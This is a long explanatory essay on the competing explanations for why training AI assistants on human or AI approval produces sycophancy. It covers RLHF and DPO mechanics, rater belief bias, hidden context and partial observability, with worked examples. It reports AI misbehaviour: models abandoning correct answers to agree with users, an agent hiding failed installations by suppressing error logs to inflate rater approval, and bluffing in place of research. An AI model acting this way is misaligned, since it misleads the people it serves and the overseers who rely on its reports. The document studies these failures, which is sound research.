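# Why Optimizing for Approval Produces Sycophancy: The Competing Explanations

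## How assistants are trained on approval, and what counts as sycophancy

AI assistants are sycophantic when they sacrifice accuracy or sound judgment to match what the user believes or wants to hear. Chatbots agree with mistaken users, drop correct answers when a user questions them, and praise weak work. In the last stage of development, companies train these systems to give responses that people or other AI models approve of, and most explanations of sycophancy trace it to this training.

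The competing explanations disagree about what goes wrong in training. Raters may reward their own beliefs, fail to recognize which answer is true, or have a slight preference for agreement that training amplifies. Other accounts attribute sycophancy to training that optimizes the reward signal beyond the range where it is informative, to an agreeable character the model learned from text, or to imitation of examples and other models. These explanations place the fault at different stages of training, which work quite differently.

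### From text prediction to an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

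Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that change. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the classic account, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Newer recipes rely more on examples written by models. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, drawn largely from models such as GPT-4o. An assistant can therefore learn another assistant's way of responding before any rater has compared responses.

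Imitation teaches the model what a response looks like, but not which of two responses is better, so developers also collect comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Training on such pairs is called preference optimization.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

The usual first step is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y). The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

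P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

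Only differences between reward scores matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning. More important for sycophancy, the reward model learns from raters' choices but not their reasons, so the data look the same whether a rater picked an answer because it was correct or because it was pleasant. Lambert also notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the responses may be wrong.

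Next comes the optimization. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers do not let it run free. They maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of SFT, and the KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The best possible solution has a simple form:

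π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained model is the old model with every response reweighted by its reward. Suppose π₀ gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, A's share rises to about 40%. With β = 0.25 it rises to 93%. A small β means strong optimization pressure, the term for how far training or selection pushes a model toward high-reward responses. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their β grows with the pressure.)

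Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around to express the reward through the model itself:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons:

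−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are largest for the pairs that the model currently ranks most wrongly. DPO assumes the same preference formula as RLHF and aims for the same optimum, so if the comparisons favor agreement, switching to DPO does not by itself remove that bias.

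Best-of-N is cruder and needs no further training of the assistant. The model draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If one response in ten is of a kind that always scores highest, best-of-8 returns that kind 57% of the time. Best-of-N can only select from what the model already produces, which makes it a convenient way to study which responses a reward model scores highly. Developers also use a close relative, rejection sampling, in which they fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring responses.

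Assistants are no longer trained on approval alone. Since late 2024, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a math problem, so there is no rater to please. By 2026, some developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Preference optimization is still the stage that shapes tone and manner, and it covers the questions whose answers no program can check.

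### Whose approval

"Approval" covers several arrangements. In one, used by OpenAI in 2022, contractors judged answers to prompts that came mostly from customers. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, without seeing the context in which the writer would use the answer. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a label from only one person.

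In Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude, by contrast, the rater held the conversation with the model and then chose between two replies, so the person whose opinions appeared in the conversation also judged the replies. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, and credits the question to John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

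Ordinary users also rate answers. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies use some of these clicks for training and some only to compare models. The person who clicks thumbs-up is also the person the answer may flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on such clicks.

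Many raters are AI models. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. With rubrics, a newer technique, a model writes a checklist for each prompt and a judge model grades responses against it. An explanation of sycophancy that rests on human vanity does not easily apply to an assistant that got most of its feedback from AI models. The leading companies have not made public how they mix human and AI judgments.

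### What counts as sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Greece and point out that it implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presumes human agency. They also found that researchers test for it in five different ways. The definition at the start of this section requires only a pattern in the answers, not a motive. That pattern takes three main forms.

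Deference is moving toward a view or answer that the user states in the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked assistants to analyze famous poems that the prompt credited to the wrong poet. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" would still accept a user's claim that Sylvia Plath wrote it.

Capitulation is dropping an answer because the user objects, even though the user offers no new evidence. In another of their examples, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, GPT-4 apologized and switched to India.

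Social sycophancy is unwarranted praise, or validation of the user's conduct, feelings or self-image. For example, a user who stood up a friend asks whether that was all right, and the assistant commends the user for setting boundaries. Cheng and colleagues sort such behavior into validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral inconsistency, as summarized in *PARROT* (2025), a paper on a related benchmark. This form is harder to identify because there is no reference answer for how warm a reply should be. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it can occur without any change in the model's underlying judgment, and that whether it is a fault depends on context, whereas researchers broadly agree that giving way on substance is bad.

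Ignorance can look like sycophancy. A model that has wrongly learned that India grew the most rice will agree with a user who thinks so, but it would have given anyone the same answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. Shapira and colleagues use a looser measure, which counts agreement with any false view that the prompt states or implies. This excludes mistakes on prompts that contain no view, but it still includes agreement from a model that would have made the same mistake without seeing the view.

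A changed answer can also be a reasonable update, because what a user says is evidence, sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance and answer B 30%, and users name B three times as often when B is true as when A is. Once a user names B, the odds are 9 to 7 in favor of B, so the model should switch. A model that started out 99% sure of A should still give B only about 3%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy without some idea of how confident the model was and how much the user was likely to know. Sharma and colleagues call the proper amount of updating a nuanced question. Their test prompts avoid part of this problem by having users add that they are really not sure, which should make the evidence weak.

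### From a thought experiment to measurements

The idea that training on approval would produce sycophants came before good evidence that it did. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in interviews and trials, so three kinds can pass: Saints, who want to help; Schemers, who have plans of their own; and Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions.

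The argument behind the story is that human evaluators will sometimes approve of bad behavior because it looks good. Cotra imagined a financial adviser model that puts its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. Punishing such behavior afterward might produce an honest model, or one that hides the behavior better. Cotra also reported the optimists' reply that advanced models may have no goals of this sort, and that the characters in the story are too human.

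Researchers narrowed the idea of sycophancy to something easier to measure. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that models tend to repeat back a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants the following year. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term's meaning from Cotra's people-pleasers, to repeating preferred answers, to the now-popular definition of favoring responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

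In Cotra's story, the Sycophants please whoever judges them, and the child they work for is also their judge. In a pipeline like OpenAI's in 2022, the raters who judge the model and the users it serves are usually different people. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers. If the raters held that misconception and marked down responses that contradict it, training would produce a model that repeats the error to everyone, including users who know better. That would be a failure of training on approval but not sycophancy, because the model would give the same answer whoever asked.

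A sycophantic answer changes with the user's view. In the formula for the ideal trained model, that view is part of the prompt x. It can affect the response only through the starting model π₀, which may already tend to agree with the user, or through the reward r(x, y), which may be higher for a false answer when the user has endorsed it. A general preference among raters for popular opinions has neither effect, so an explanation of sycophancy has to account for why the model follows the particular user's view rather than the majority view.

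## The view that raters reward their own beliefs

In this explanation, raters can reward their own beliefs without being vain or careless. Someone who compares two answers to a factual question has to decide which is correct, often with little to go on except their own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, a sincere rater will mark the wrong answer as better.

By itself, raters' preference for their own beliefs would only teach a model the popular opinion among raters. Sycophancy also requires that the view a user states in the prompt predict what the rater believes. The reward model receives the prompt but not the rater's beliefs. If raters keep preferring responses that match the stated view, the reward model learns to score those responses higher, and optimization then trains the assistant to follow whatever view the user states.

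Suppose that 40% of raters hold a misconception, and that each rater picks the answer matching their own belief 90% of the time. A prompt states the misconception, and a rater compares a response that agrees with one that corrects it. If the rater wrote the prompt and meant it, agreement wins 90% of comparisons. The log-odds, which are the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry formula infers, are ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.2. An independent rater has only a 40% chance of sharing the misconception, so agreement wins

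0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

of comparisons, and the log-odds are −0.32. The raters and their beliefs are the same in both cases. Only the assignment of prompts to raters has changed, and that is enough to flip the sign of the reward for agreement.

How often the false answer wins:

| The user states | Rater wrote the prompt | Independent rater |
|---|---|---|
| the misconception | 90% | 42% |
| no view | 42% | 42% |
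| the truth | 10% | 42% |

With independent raters, the model learns the same slight preference for the truth whatever the user says. If 60% of raters held the misconception, that column would show 58% in every row. When the raters wrote the prompts themselves, the reward favors the user's view whether it is right or wrong.

Raters' beliefs can also be partly linked to users' beliefs. If a rater has probability q of sharing the misconception in a prompt, agreement wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, which exceeds one half when q does. A company that sends prompts to raters from the user's country might raise q to 0.7 on a question that divides countries, and agreement would then win 66% of the time. Independent raters therefore weaken the effect only to the extent that their beliefs are unrelated to users' beliefs.

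### What the reward model does not receive

A rater's beliefs affect the feedback but are not an input to the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that fits this description hidden context. It gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which badly hurts the students who need it.

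Standard preference learning provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives, with all the hidden contexts pooled together. The count largely ignores how much a choice matters to the rater, and a rater who is certain of the right answer gets the same single vote as one with a vague impression.

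Pooling of this kind produces the constant column in the table, but it no longer describes the data well once prompts reveal the hidden trait. If students mentioned their family income when they asked about college, the reward model could learn to recommend the grant to those who needed it, and most people would call that good personalization. When a user states a misconception, the model can learn in the same way which answer that user will like. Unlike income, a false belief is not a reason to give someone a different answer, but a set of comparisons doesn't record that distinction.

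Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward models output a range of possible scores for each response, and the range widens where raters' choices conflict. On data that mixed two labeling goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, differences between responses explained only 53% of the variation in one version's scores, compared with 89% and 77% for the two goals separately. The method should flag questions on which independent raters split by belief. It would probably do worse when raters label their own prompts, because people who state the same view would then choose consistently, and there would be little conflict to detect.

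### When the rater wrote the prompt

Following this reasoning, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that "author-coupled" labeling, in which the person who supplies the prompt also labels the responses, yields more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labeling does. They did not test the conjecture.

The bias they describe favors agreement with whatever view the prompt expresses. It can favor users on both sides of the same dispute, so a company could not cancel it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side. They measure it by taking the log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one and averaging over all such pairs. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

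They also separate two reasons why a rater might favor agreement. One is self-agreement, the mechanism described so far, and the other is a preference for responses that feel supportive or save the user's face, which a rater can have without sharing the user's belief. Sending prompts to independent raters should weaken self-agreement but may not do much to reduce the preference for support, since a stranger can also prefer the kinder reply.

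*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) comes closest to a test. It examines three public datasets of human comparisons between responses. A language model scored each response on a scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

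The margin was +10.6% in HH-RLHF, which comes from Anthropic's early labeling, where raters judged answers to their own prompts. It was +8.6% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors also vote on answers to their own prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a third dataset, Community Alignment, where the margin was only +1.5%. Annotators for that dataset judged responses to prompts the researchers had chosen as well as to their own.

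The conjecture predicts this order, but the comparison is loose. Community Alignment is partly author-coupled, because annotators wrote every turn after the first. It also used paid annotators from five countries, offered them four deliberately varied responses at a time, and included more prompts about moral and personal matters. About 70% of its pairs were ties on agreeableness, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF. Ties do not explain the whole difference, because among the pairs that did differ, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

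The breakdown by topic gives the conjecture less support. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF, and −2.3% in Community Alignment. The large gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits the conjecture. But people judged answers to their own prompts in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and the margins there differ by 20 points, so something besides authorship must account for much of that difference.

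Thumbs-up data always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and a user whose misconception is corrected has no second answer to compare with the correction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses the GPT-4o update the company withdrew. OpenAI believed that the reward signal from users' clicks, combined with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Users who tried the model in a small test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

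That split between users and outside judges fits the conjecture, but the episode is weaker evidence that users reward agreement with their own beliefs in particular. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and the failures it listed were mostly emotional: validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Thumbs data also makes it nearly impossible to tell whether users are rewarding agreement or emotional support, because the person who holds the belief is also the one who enjoys the support.

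### Belief bias in human judgment

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people judge arguments by what they already believe. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) describes a classic experiment in which Evans and colleagues asked people whether syllogisms were logically valid. Participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though that effect was weaker.

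Psychologists explain this result in different ways. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018) describes the selective scrutiny account, in which people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason harder about unbelievable ones. A rater who did this would accept an error they already believe and look for faults in a correct answer they disbelieve. Other psychologists think belief influences people only after they notice that the premises allow the conclusion but don't require it. Even on that account, belief would affect many ratings, because a rater can seldom prove or refute a chatbot's answer from what is on the screen.

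Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, studied a task closer to a rater's. Participants in their first experiment judged 56 claims about 14 public controversies, such as whether German biomass could already meet all of Germany's fuel demand (it could not). They made more errors on false claims that fit their beliefs, and they took longer to judge correctly when their beliefs conflicted with the facts. A later experiment with 226 people found the same pattern after controlling for what participants knew about each claim. Raters in a hurry are therefore likely to rely more on their beliefs.

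These experiments make the first step of the mechanism credible but have no bearing on the second, because participants judged claims and arguments rather than replies to another person whose view they could see. The experiments also used topics on which people have opinions. Many raters have no belief about which country grows the most rice, so self-agreement can't predict how they would choose.

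### Experts, careful raters and AI judges

If raters reward their own beliefs, raters with more accurate beliefs should reduce sycophancy. If only 5% of a pool of experts held the misconception in the earlier example, and they served as independent raters, the response that agreed with it would win just 14% of comparisons. Knowledge may also reduce the bias itself. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026) found that students who knew more about a topic paid more balanced attention to the two sides and later produced more balanced arguments.

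Using experts who write their own prompts is a less obvious improvement. Most of what they state about their field is true, so the response that agrees with them is usually the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data can still learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even when agreement was rewarded because it was correct. The assistant may then defer to a confused beginner the way it learned to defer to specialists.

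An outside expert also judges some things differently from the user, regardless of what either believes. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users of AI coaching agents, three experts and a language model rated the same 155 conversations. They agreed most on fairly objective questions about goal-setting and least on questions about motivational interviewing, a counseling technique. Replacing the user's ratings with an outsider's may therefore change the reward most on personal matters, where a developer also wants to know the user's own impression.

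Under this mechanism in particular, asking raters to be careful may not help, because a mistaken rater can faithfully follow an instruction to reward honesty and still choose a false answer they believe is true. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of HH-RLHF, had explicit instructions that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless found in the same data that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred.

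In experiments, raters have also shown this bias after being told to be objective. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, and to consider only the quality of the justification. The more participants supported a policy, the higher they tended to rate bad arguments for it (correlations of 0.16 to 0.38 across the five topics) and the lower they tended to rate bad arguments against it (−0.47 to −0.61).

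A company could instead select raters who think carefully. In the Finnish study, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking and scientific reasoning rated fallacies lower overall. But people can be better critics in general and still be less critical of their own side. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) found no significant link between greater thoughtfulness and a smaller bias toward one's own side, and the review *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) describes several earlier studies with the same result. Marin and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results, including some in which more sophisticated thinkers were more biased. Testing what candidates know seems safer than testing how they think.

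Adding more raters per prompt helps only if most of them are right. In the worked example, a majority vote of three independent raters cuts the agreeing answer's share of wins from 42% to 38%. If 80% of raters held the misconception, the false answer would win 74% of single judgments and 83% of three-way votes. A company that dropped raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would then drop the ones without the misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that quality control based on agreement does not remove biases that raters share because of their working conditions.

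AI judges are the hardest case for this view to explain. An AI judge does not write the user's prompt, and its beliefs come from its own training. If it rewarded only those beliefs, it would produce the same errors for every user. Yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can reward agreement with the user. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a judge that used them. The prompt for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

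After 1,000 training steps, models trained to favor these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for models trained to favor the opposite values. The effect is small, even though the researchers chose values likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. Still, a judge using the social harmony rubric can reward agreement with a user's mistake without sharing the mistake. A preference for supportive answers, which Shapira and colleagues distinguish from self-agreement, is enough, and here the rubric makes that preference a rule. Self-agreement could explain an AI judge's preference only if the judge adopted the user's belief from reading the prompt, in which case the judge would already be sycophantic.

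## The view that raters cannot see whether an answer is true

Raters can train an assistant to be sycophantic even if they have no stake in any answer and would always reward the truth if they could recognize it. Often they can't tell which answer is true, because they may have only a few minutes per comparison, no access to the sources behind an answer, and no training in the subject. They reward the answer that looks right, so an assistant optimized for their approval learns to give answers that look right. This can happen even when raters hold no false beliefs and only lack information.

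### What training rewards when raters see only part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences formally. Write s for everything that happened while an assistant did a task, and G(s) for how good that was by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what probably happened. They compare two observations by their expected value under that belief, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry formula. But the training algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of s itself, so the reward it infers is

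G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

G_obs is the value the rater expects s to have, given what the rater can observe of it. If comparisons are unlimited and each s always produces the same observation, RLHF favors the policy (the assistant's way of behaving) with the highest average G_obs, which the paper calls J_obs. The result also holds for DPO. The true objective, J, is the average of G.

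The rater's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. On average, overestimation minus underestimation equals J_obs − J. If a policy maximizes J_obs but has a lower J than the best policy, its J_obs − J must be larger than the best policy's, so it must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises both the overestimation error and J_obs, and overjustification when a policy lowers both the underestimation error and J.

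One of their examples has both failures in it. A software agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics chips, worth another 10. A failed attempt costs 5. The agent can also run the CUDA command with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A rater who knew about such a hidden failure would take off a further r points. When the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have failed and hidden it. If the rater gives the second story probability p, the log looks worth 1 − p(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding failures pays whenever

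p < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the rater has to be at least 83% sure of a cover-up before training stops rewarding cover-ups. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and p is also one half. Installing openly is worth 3.5 points on average, and it looks worth 3.5 to the rater. Installing with errors switched off is worth only 3 points on average but looks worth 4.5.

A more suspicious rater causes overjustification instead. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, so training selects it. The agent then attempts an installation it should have skipped, in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

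In simulations of this example with a synthetic rater, the agent switched between hiding and openness exactly where the formula predicts. But the environments were tiny, and the theorem describes an optimum that real training may not reach. A chatbot's answer also differs from a log file because the rater can read all of it but can't see whether it is true. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the framework to raters who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a proof who can't tell whether it is correct. The paper also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which trained models misled people who were short of time or expertise.

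### Reporting what a human would conclude

An earlier version of the problem concerns what a model learns to report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted video. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video still looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

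The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different ways of answering fit such data. A *direct translator* puts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the same video and plan. The two give identical answers in every training case that people judged correctly, so those cases don't favor honesty. If people judged some cases wrongly, the data favor the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

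Researchers have still looked for a training method that favors the direct translator. One proposal was to reward answers that vary more with the AI's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a model uses its internal state as a random seed to pick any story consistent with the video, so its answers vary a great deal without being more honest.

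A chatbot that acted as a human simulator would give the answer a rater would accept after reading the exchange, even if the model had information showing that the answer was false. This would count as sycophancy only if the rater's conclusion changed with what the user said.

### How much checking is enough

Some of the time, a rater does find out. Suppose a rater can check a share v of answers, approves every truth they check, and rejects every error they check. When they don't check, they approve an answer that agrees with the user 80% of the time and a surprising truth 50% of the time. If the user is wrong, the two responses earn approval at these rates:

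agreement: 0.8(1 − v)

surprising truth: v + 0.5(1 − v)

| Share checked | Approval for agreeing | Approval for the surprising truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 72% | 55% |
| 23% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% | 75% |

Agreement earns more approval when v is below 3/13, or about 0.23. In general, the threshold is d/(1 + d), where d is the gap between the approval rates for agreement and truth when the rater doesn't check. The threshold is 9% for a gap of 10 points and 50% for the largest possible gap, where unchecked agreement always wins approval and unchecked truth never does. So fairly modest checking is enough for honesty to earn more approval in this example, provided the rater checks both kinds of answer equally often and never gets a check wrong.

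The relevant v is the share of answers that raters check on the topic in question. A rater who looks up every question about geography and none about tax law may check half of all answers, but v is zero for tax law. The reward model's input includes the prompt, so it can learn to favor agreement on tax law and accuracy on geography.

Raters may also check an answer more often when it surprises them. Suppose they check 40% of surprising answers and 10% of agreeing ones, and as a result approve 72% of false answers that agree with them and 70% of true answers that surprise them. If they instead checked 25% of both, they would approve 60% of the false answers and 62.5% of the true ones. The average rate of checking is the same, but raters approve more of the false answers in the first case.

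*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theory in which a company wants its model to look reliable and users, unsure how reliable it is, check its answers. If users check surprising answers more often, answers close to their own views are checked less. When the company advertises high enough precision, this difference in checking is enough to make the model sycophantic, even without any reward for agreement. The incentive fades as the model's real precision approaches the advertised figure.

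### From looking right to agreeing with the user

The checking example assumed that agreement looks more plausible than a surprising truth (80% against 50%), but a rater's limited knowledge does not guarantee this. Raters may find an answer plausible because it is confident, well organized or close to what most people think. Training on such judgments would produce the same persuasive errors for every user, unless the user's stated view affects what seems plausible to the rater.

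Even unbiased raters can favor answers that agree with the user, because a rater who knows nothing about a topic may reasonably take the user's view as evidence. Suppose users who state a view are right 70% of the time, and raters know only this. An answer that agrees with the user then looks 70% likely to be true, and one that contradicts the user looks 30% likely.

An assistant that always agrees is right 70% of the time and looks right 70% of the time. An assistant that always tells the truth is right every time, but it agrees with the user in 70% of cases and contradicts them in the rest, so on average it looks right

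0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. Training prefers the one that always agrees. By the definitions above, this is deceptive inflation and overjustification at once. The raters' estimates are perfectly calibrated, and their only failing is that they can't tell which users belong to the mistaken 30%.

The same arithmetic limits the explanation. If users were right only 40% of the time on a topic full of popular misconceptions, constant agreement would look right 40% of the time, honesty 52%, and constant contradiction 60%, so training would produce a model that contradicts users. The mechanism therefore predicts deference where users are usually right, and more deference toward users who seem to be experts. It does not predict agreement with users whose claims the rater would expect to be false.

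The user's view has a more direct effect when the user is also the judge. Economists have studied this situation in offices and newspapers. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluation. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the core of the model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work at finding a better one. If no further evidence will arrive, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee benefits from shifting the report toward what the boss already thinks.

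Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a similar result for news in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). A rational reader who is unsure of a source's quality will think better of it when its reports match the reader's expectations, so news firms slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs. This slant can leave everyone in the market worse off.

When users rate answers to their own questions, these models make the same prediction as self-agreement, but for a different reason. The rater uses their own belief to estimate competence because they have nothing else to judge by, not because they value agreement for its own sake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that fits this account. Participants had more confidence in the capability and reliability of a sycophantic AI model. But they also rated it as more moral, which suggests they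 may simply have liked it more.

On personal matters, even an independent rater depends on the user's account. Someone who rates advice about a quarrel has read only one side of it, so advice that accepts that side fits everything they know about the quarrel. The assistant has no facts that the rater lacks. At most, it could allow for the fact that such accounts tend to be one-sided, and a rater could do that too.

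### Whether raters could allow for their blind spots

One objection is that sensible raters know what they can't see and can, in principle, fully correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. Such a rater would barely need to look at the answers, because they would already know how often this assistant's agreeing answers are false and would score them accordingly.

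Real raters don't know this, and the assistant's behavior changes as training goes on. A good track record doesn't help them much either when they compare two answers from the same model, since it applies equally to both.

Another example in the paper shows that sometimes no rating strategy is good enough. In a chatbot version, the assistant can admit that it doesn't know, bluff, or do real research. A bluff and a researched answer look identical to the rater. Research is the best choice, but it sometimes finds nothing, and the assistant then visibly admits that it doesn't know. If the rater prefers answers that look researched, training favors bluffing, which always produces such an answer. If the rater prefers admissions of ignorance, the assistant learns to admit ignorance without doing any research. If the rater is indifferent, training doesn't favor research over the other options. Similarly,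 raters who marked down all agreement they couldn't verify would teach the assistant to dispute users who are right.

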